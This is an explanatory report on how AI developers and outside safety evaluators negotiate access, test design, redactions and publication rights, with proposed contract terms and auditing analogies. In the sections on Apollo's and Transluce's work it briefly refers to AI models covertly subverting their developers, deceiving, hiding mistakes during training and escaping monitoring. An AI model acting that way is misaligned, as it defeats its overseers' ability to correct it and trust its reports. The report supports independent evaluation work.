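By November 2026, agreements between AI developers and evaluators differed widely on who set the scope, who chose the methods and test items, what access the developer could withhold, who controlled the report, and whether the evaluator could tell readers about the limits on the evaluation. Even the agreements that one evaluator, METR, had made with OpenAI and Anthropic differed widely from each other.

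### Access decides which tests are possible

The access a developer grants limits which tests an evaluator can run. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into ways of examining the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
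|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal data as well | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine the model's internals fully and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose their access levels as a way to define it.

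In the forty-item intrusion test, a group with AL1 access can count how often the model breaks in. With AL2, it might also see log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If the model never typed the right command, these would show whether it came close. With AL3, the group could retrain the model so that it stops refusing. A developer that grants only AL1 rules out the other designs without reading them, so choosing the access level can work as an indirect veto.

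Limited time can have the same effect. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest evaluations Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days. Suppose each attempt at an item takes six hours and the developer lets the group run ten at once. In five days, the group can make 200 attempts, or five at each of 40 items. If the model solves an item one time in ten, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. In four weeks, the group could make 28 attempts per item, which would raise that chance to 95%.

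Developers have legitimate reasons for caution. Log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and structure, and an evaluator that tests several companies' models may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. Supervising a long evaluation also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and on-site rooms for reading documents.

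### Testing without an invitation

Once a model is on sale, a researcher can test it through an ordinary account. Charnock and colleagues point out that the researcher will face the public version's safeguards, as well as request limits that may leave too few results to be statistically significant.

The terms of service can also stop an evaluation, even if they don't mention evaluation. A customer who asks a model to help break into a network may be violating the terms. The developer may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal, and it can close the account either way.

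In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. They also asked companies not to suspend these researchers' accounts, since researchers can't finish a test without access. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer an independent appeal against suspensions.

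The proposal has no legal force. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms. Longpre and a larger group renewed the call for safe harbours in 2025. The agreements developers announced in 2026 cover only organisations the developers had chosen, and don't help a researcher whose account a developer has closed.

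Evaluators have more freedom when a developer publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own computers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* comes with a list of its past evaluations that shows whether the company was involved in each. Three evaluations from 2025 are labeled "No company involvement", and all three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which have public weights. The listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships.

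### OpenAI's terms before the embedded assessments

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 allow an evaluator to use its work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it reveals no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves the publication in writing. OpenAI describes this approval as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. But the excerpt doesn't list any grounds for refusal, so its wording gives the company more power to refuse than that description suggests.

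The excerpt also treats the evaluator's own results as confidential if they come from a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. They stay confidential until OpenAI releases the model or agrees otherwise, even if it shelves the model because of what the evaluator found. Another excerpt is less restrictive because its confidentiality terms end after two years, except for trade secrets, and don't cover non-commercial research results from a model that is already public.

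OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and says payment never depends on the results. Some decline the money. METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free model use.

OpenAI has also given outside experts a right to comment on its own evaluation. Before it released its gpt-oss models, the experts reviewed its method for estimating how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. An evaluator could treat a developer's comments in the same way.

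A pilot in the summer of 2026 had more restrictive terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They saw internal code and documents and talked to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions, but they disclosed that restriction and said they expected more transparency in future.

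In September, OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessments in general. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that developers would get time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them, and could request redactions. *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, lists further principles: clearly defined and agreed claims, access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, and competent, independent evaluators. The proposed subjects for assessment include safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents.

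A report can be easier to interpret when the developer and evaluator have agreed on the claim being tested. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and wants each claim to state its assumptions and the conditions it covers. Readers can then compare the claim with the test. But if both sides must agree on the claim, the developer can veto what is tested. OpenAI also says that evaluators should be able to identify risks it has missed, and such risks are the hardest to write into an agreement beforehand.

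### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes both OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

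- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims, along with the agreed models and time periods, set the scope. Within that scope, OpenAI will provide training data, records of flagged behaviour, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), and the tools and computing power for Apollo to run its own tests. If Apollo found a problem unrelated to subversion, the agreement wouldn't entitle it to the access it needed to investigate.

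OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer whom OpenAI hasn't selected therefore can't tell Apollo something embarrassing about the company without OpenAI knowing.

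Apollo can publish what it hears from approved staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in May. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's records. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

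This rule has a legitimate purpose, because the engineer may have the dates wrong and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the facts. But it also lets OpenAI veto findings supported only by a conversation. Even if Apollo discloses the refusal, readers may not learn enough to tell whether it concerned a forgotten week in May or something much worse.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will give Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge for themselves.

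That is a real protection, but a passage can be both confidential and unfavourable. For example, Apollo might find that a training method had rewarded models for hiding mistakes, and the details of that method might be a trade secret. Apollo could still publish the conclusion, but readers would have to trust it without seeing the evidence. That is better than letting the developer veto the finding itself, especially if the evaluator has a good record.

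### OpenAI's other assessors

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review resembles what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmatory assessment, so OpenAI's control over the tests does little harm as long as Transluce can say which important tests are missing.

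Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which is legitimate but shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

METR has the most freedom over methods. Its first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Within that run and the agreed access, METR will set its own priorities and decide how to search and experiment. It has also tentatively agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent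 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ideally, METR had wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team.

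OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Their access may be deep for the systems that OpenAI picked, but an employee can usually ask a colleague about something that isn't on a list.

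### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October 2026, gives evaluators access closer to that of employees. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

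Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. It worries that the architecture could leak because METR can also work for Anthropic's competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

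METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a public complaint from an evaluator it invited would be embarrassing.

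Only METR has these terms. Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations with the access Anthropic gives them, and need its approval to publish.
- In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

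SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

Anthropic starts new evaluators on stricter terms because they haven't yet shown they can keep secrets or do the work well. A right to redact would protect the secrets, but an approval right also lets Anthropic reject a report that contains none. A new evaluator hoping to move to less strict terms may reasonably wonder whether a harsh first report would hurt its chances, even if Anthropic would never hold one against it.

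Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially independent, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of another partnership. Clubic reports that Anthropic thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work. METR takes no money from the large developers but uses their models for free. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement.

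METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports before it began working inside the company. In its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic cited was in the public version. In 2026, it reviewed the February report's section on the risks of AI that automates AI research. Under the heading "Redaction decisions", METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report.

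METR also said that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer can therefore approve a company's redactions even when much of the evidence was never in the document. METR published reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November.

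### Google, Meta and xAI

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR has partly described the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, but METR states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

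All four companies accepted a report that told readers whether important information was missing, so competitors can agree to a common rule on disclosure, at least for a pilot. Their agreement is weak evidence of the terms that Google or Meta would accept for a test that might delay a release. METR says xAI has provided access and free model use, but that statement doesn't cover who controls the scope or the report.

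### The terms side by side

"Not reported" means only that the accounts named above don't give the term, which a contract may settle.

| Arrangement | Scope | Methods and items | What the developer may withhold | Control of the report | Can the evaluator disclose limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Open-ended testing of a particular capability | Evaluator chooses | Deeper access, unless OpenAI thinks the test needs it | OpenAI approves in writing | The contract's terms are confidential |
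| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | Not reported | Not reported | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | Not the redactions, independently |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four agreed claims | Apollo runs its own tests | Anything infeasible, insecure or proprietary, and staff OpenAI hasn't selected | Apollo, subject to redaction and attestation | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR chooses | Anything outside the agreed access | Not reported | Not reported |
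| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not reported | Models, documents and staff OpenAI hasn't approved | Not reported | Not reported |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire uses its own platform | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | METR chooses | Customer data, privileged information, architecture | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Yes, including excessive redactions |
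| Anthropic's second tier | Not reported | Not reported | More than in the third tier | Evaluator, subject to redactions | Yes, including disputed redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Whatever Anthropic decides | Anthropic approves | Not reported |
| METR's pilot with four developers | Risks from agents used internally | Not reported | Not reported | Companies approve the release of non-public information | Yes, important redactions |

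None of these arrangements explicitly lets a developer remove individual items or choose the scoring. Developers influence the design mainly by agreeing on the scope and deciding what evaluators can see. A rule that only let evaluators choose the methods would therefore leave developers with most of their influence.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". The following month, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

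Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control. The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. One of the people said the companies were also discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work and whether to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One source said Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have changed by 8 October.

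Anthropic replied that the description wasn't accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

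These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic did not deny in its reply that it had sought control in some talks, and the terms it announced a week later are consistent with both that reply and the source's claim that its position had shifted. OpenAI's denial covers approval of the full text, but a company can control a good deal without that. Reuters saw a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, but did not say whose contract it was. The reach of such a restriction depends on what counts as confidential, and in the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, the term includes the evaluator's own results on unreleased models.

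The summer monitoring pilot also doesn't fit OpenAI's description of its standard practice, since METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators contrasted the pilot with some earlier work, so OpenAI could call it an exception, but readers had no way to know about that exception until the evaluators published their summary on 22 October, more than two months after the pilot ended.

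The companies' fear of leaks is at least partly justified, because an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could help a competitor without copying any files. But evaluators may need the same information to judge the risk, as another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters, and then the two sides argue over redactions. A government rule could settle that argument. The White House accord on AI, which leading AI executives signed in late September, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

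### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni, quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to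 imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

Wang didn't say that OpenAI had given her the same reason, but she warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and called the matter a significant breach of trust. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had published.

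Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The researchers know what they said to METR but have an interest in defending their conduct. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records, but without them outsiders can't check whether the three broke a rule, or which one.

Balesni and Korbak both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship, and announced the new agreement with METR about six weeks later. But an evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Whatever the truth about the three dismissals, engineers who can't tell which conversations with METR are part of their job and which could get them fired are safer saying less. A list of approved employees makes the rule clearer for the people on it, but gives everyone else another reason not to talk.

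### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The METR and Redwood investigators of the Hugging Face incident described some of the pressure on them, which gives rare evidence of how evaluators make decisions when they depend on a developer. Reuters explains how they gathered the evidence and edited their report.

OpenAI first planned for two days of on-site work, but the investigation grew to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Had they stopped after two days, their account of the incident would have relied on less complete records. Nothing in this account shows that OpenAI withheld the transcripts on purpose, and the company did extend the visits. But evaluators can't count on noticing every gap in the data they receive.

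The short visits also affected the analysis. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the work to AI agents, which the investigators say have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones treats this as a reason to doubt that the study was complete. More time would have let people check more of the records, though they would still have needed AI help with so many.

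After OpenAI gave feedback on a draft, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Editing for clarity usually helps readers, and OpenAI's staff knew the systems well enough to spot misleading wording. Changes of emphasis are harder to judge. If an evaluator moves a finding from the first page to the twentieth, fewer people will read it, even though nothing has been removed. The investigators said they had noted every important redaction, but that statement wouldn't have covered changes of emphasis, so it matters that they mentioned those separately.

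The investigators also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls when they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is similar to the problem of tests that nobody proposes. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone, because the investigators could work out for themselves what effect a harsher report might have. Their motive wasn't necessarily selfish, since the public may learn more overall if a slightly gentler report makes the next company more willing to open its records. But readers who want to know what happened at OpenAI still get an account that the investigators wrote partly with other companies in mind.

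METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. Their defence is somewhat persuasive, because the report was unflattering to OpenAI and Korbak credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident. The investigators also admitted that they were worried about deterring others, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted only to please the company.

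The admission is good evidence that dependence affected the writing, but it doesn't show how much, or whether the first draft would have led any reader to a different conclusion. To find out, someone independent would have to compare the draft that OpenAI saw with the version that METR and Redwood published.

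## Terms that allow review and protect the evidence

The METR and Redwood investigators' concern about deterring other developers did not come from a contract clause, so a better contract might not have changed what they wrote. But contract terms can limit more direct kinds of influence. The terms below would let a developer point out errors and prevent harm while the evaluator keeps control of the design. Each has a drawback, and several work only in combination.

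### Limits on what the developer can refuse

If the developer can comment on the design but not veto it, it can't strike items or stall the test. The evaluator may still reject a valid objection, so the report should print the objection and the evaluator's reply beside the result. This term fails if the evaluator accepts every comment because it wants access to the next model. If a developer made 30 comments, several of which made the test easier, and the evaluator accepted them all, readers should question whether the evaluator controlled the design.

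The developer still needs to be able to refuse some things, and a contract can list the grounds, such as danger to outsiders, a legal prohibition or the exposure of other people's data. The developer then can't openly refuse a test because the result might embarrass it. The list may omit an unforeseen danger, but it's more likely to include a ground that is too broad. In Apollo's pilot, UA.News reports, OpenAI may withhold information to protect intellectual property, which could cover almost anything inside an AI company. A stricter clause would require the developer to name the item, the harm and the smallest change that would prevent it. In the intrusion test, the developer couldn't remove the ten items on moving between machines by citing only "security concerns". It would have to name a specific problem, such as the test network being able to reach its office network, and the items would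 return once the group fixed the connection.

If the contract treats silence as consent after, say, five working days, the developer can't block a test by delaying its reply. But an overworked security team could miss a real danger, so silence shouldn't count as consent for a test that uses live internet access or a model with reduced safeguards. The developer could also agree on time and then take three weeks to open the account, so the contract needs a second deadline for access, and the testing period should start when the account works.

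When the two sides disagree about whether a ground applies, a neutral arbiter can decide. Using an arbiter costs money, takes time, and exposes both sides' secrets to one more person. To limit the delay, the evaluator should run the undisputed items while the arbiter considers the rest. The term fails if the developer alone picks the arbiter, or if the developer can lose the ruling and still withhold the model. In the second case, the evaluator should at least be free to report that the developer refused a test the arbiter had found acceptable.

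Someone also needs the power to penalise a developer that punishes an evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls for a protected channel for evaluators to report attempted interference, and for sanctions on companies that retaliate.

### Records of the original design

A dated, preregistered design lets readers compare the test that ran with the test the evaluator planned. The evaluator can preregister the test items without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that contains them. If either side later changes an item without disclosing it, the file will no longer produce the published string.

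Registering the design reduces flexibility somewhat, which matters because evaluators often find the most interesting behaviour by following up on something they didn't expect. They can deal with this by adding dated amendments that give reasons. The timing of registration is more important, and the group should register the design before the developer sees it. If it negotiates first, its record will show only the negotiated thirty-item test, and it can truthfully claim to have followed its plan.

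A public log would then explain the differences. Each entry would give the date, the change or refusal, who asked for it and why, and the evaluator's reply. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, which is mainly about technical failures, argues for a related record of which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. If an evaluator discovers three months later that one harness was faulty, its customers will want to know whether their tests used it. The same record would also show whether a developer had switched models on the fourth day of a ten-day test.

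A log can reveal secrets, since competitors can learn what to try from an entry such as "refused to let us examine the reward for shorter reasoning". Some entries will have to be vague or be published late. People can also avoid the log by talking on the phone. The contract can void requests made outside the log, but it can't stop an evaluator from acting on a hint.

Finally, the evaluator needs the right to tell readers what it couldn't test. Kalkar and colleagues want every verification record to list what the evaluator excluded from review and how each exclusion limits the conclusion. This does the developer little harm unless the gap is embarrassing. To be worth anything, the right has to override any clause that makes the contract's terms confidential, and it has to remain in force after the developer ends the contract.

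### How financial auditors report a restriction

Financial auditors have long experience with this last right. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The auditor chooses the procedures, including which invoices to check and which warehouses to visit. International standards also require auditors to make some procedures unpredictable, so that managers can't prepare for them.

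Two current standards cover what happens when an auditor can't get the evidence it needs. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705 (Revised) applies in many countries, and AS 3105, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies to companies listed in the United States. Under ISA 705, if undetected errors could be material, meaning large enough to influence readers' decisions, but would be confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the matter it couldn't check. If the errors could be both material and pervasive, enough to undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, meaning it gives no opinion.

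ISA 705 also sets out steps for when managers restrict an audit. The auditor asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally informs the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is practicable and lawful, or else disclaims an opinion. Under the American standard, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. Under ISA 210, another international standard, an auditor generally shouldn't accept a job if managers have already imposed a limit that would lead to a disclaimer.

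These rules work partly because a disclaimer has consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally doesn't accept accounts from a listed company whose auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so the company has a strong reason to lift the restriction. An AI developer, however, can launch a model after an evaluator's disclaimer unless a regulator or customer objects.

AI evaluators could take the rest of the framework from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. The standard also provides for qualified conclusions and disclaimers. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000 suits AI systems, though BABL AI sells AI audits and would benefit if companies agreed.

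Suppose the developer in the intrusion test refuses the ten items on moving between machines. The group had decided in advance that a score of 25% or more on the whole test would be a warning sign. Its report could read:

> We registered a design of 40 items on 3 May, before the developer saw it. On 10 May, the developer refused the ten items on moving between machines because the model might reach outside networks. We offered to run them on a sealed copy of the network, which the arbiter considered safe, but the developer declined. The model solved 6 of the 30 items we ran (20%). Its score on all 40 would have been between 15% and 40%, so the ten refused items could have raised it above our 25% threshold. We found that the model's success rate was below the threshold on the skills we tested, which did not include moving between machines. We draw no conclusion about whether it could help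 someone complete an intrusion.

The range runs from 6 out of 40, if the model would have failed all ten missing items, to 16 out of 40, if it would have solved them all. It also shows whether the restriction could affect the verdict. With a threshold of 50%, the group could have given a verdict on the overall score, because even ten more successes wouldn't have changed it.

In its last two sentences, the group draws different conclusions from the same refusal. It can give a qualified conclusion about the separate steps because it tested three of the four. A complete intrusion usually requires all four, so the gap is pervasive there and the group has to disclaim a conclusion.

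A restriction can also affect other parts of an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 28 earlier works, proposes that evaluation reports cover six kinds of context: who the auditor is, the scope, the methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the work. In the example, the refused items belong under scope, and a ten-day limit or a cap on attempts would belong under resources.

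The analogy with accounting is imperfect because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as a fair set of accounts, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what a sufficient test would contain. A lazy evaluator could propose an easy test, run all of it and report no restrictions. Readers can learn from the statement what the developer prevented, but they still have to judge whether the original plan was any good.

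### What the proposed standards ask

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard is that evaluators should at least be able to query the model in open-ended ways, and ideally have access to its internals. They should also have enough time and computing power for exploratory tests, and "analytic autonomy over evaluation scope, methods and the presentation of results". A developer's right of approval would be hard to reconcile with autonomy over methods. But in their summary, Adan and colleagues mention no procedure for a single disputed item, such as one that the developer considers dangerous.

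More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, in September 2026. The signatories want evaluators to have "full editorial control" and access like that of a company's highly privileged employees. They would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also want companies to limit their non-disclosure agreements.

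The letter calls for protection against retaliation for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods". This implies that evaluators choose the methods, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a method is reasonable, or whether a developer may see or refuse individual test items. The letter sets a time limit and a list of grounds for redactions but not for objections to a test, so a developer could follow its rules on publication and still argue that a particular test was unreasonable.

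Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more explicit. They want auditors to choose specific methods, adjust the scope as problems emerge, and "define evaluation metrics and criteria" rather than just validate approaches that the company has already selected. Companies would get structured opportunities to correct factual errors, which amounts to a right to comment. The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit:

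- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

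The levels mainly concern how much an auditor has to take on trust. The rule that auditors choose methods is a separate principle, so a high level doesn't necessarily mean the developer had no say over the items. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would gain influence if companies adopted its proposals.

Apollo Research published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026, describing them as a framework centred on publicly reported assessments of specific claims. Whoever words the claims therefore sets the scope, as in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Under its earlier conflict-of-interest norms, from November 2025, Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation and turns down work that would misrepresent its results. Those norms constrain Apollo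 and its staff, but they can't stop a developer from refusing a test.

### What the law requires

Few laws deal with evaluation design directly. The American rows in this table are based on summaries by Kalkar and colleagues, and "none reported" means only that those summaries include no such rule.

| Measure | What it does | Limit on choosing the evaluator | Limit on choosing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
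| EU code of practice | Signatories have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions | The evaluator must be qualified and independent | No express ban on developer approval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers undergo annual outside audits of catastrophic risk from 2028 | The auditor must be qualified and independent | None reported |
| California SB 813 | The state designates qualified verification organisations, but nobody has to use one | None reported | None reported |
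| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | None reported | None reported |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot programme assesses AI systems | The state selects up to five organisations | The state sets the risk standards |

None of these measures clearly stops a developer from picking a lenient evaluator among those that qualify. Connecticut comes closest because the state selects the organisations, though five organisations may still differ in strictness. SB 813 could help indirectly by requiring applicants to show "documented methods". If an organisation's usual methods are on file, readers can ask why it left one out of an evaluation.

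The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A signatory appoints its own evaluators. If it can't find a suitable one despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can go ahead without one, but must allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. A developer with very demanding criteria might therefore never find a suitable evaluator. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on who should count as qualified and independent, so developers may come to have less say over the criteria.

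The code addresses some ways a developer can misuse a test. For evaluators who get access after a model's release, signatories promise not to train on the test's inputs or outputs without permission. They also promise not to retaliate over testing or publication, as long as the evaluator follows certain rules.

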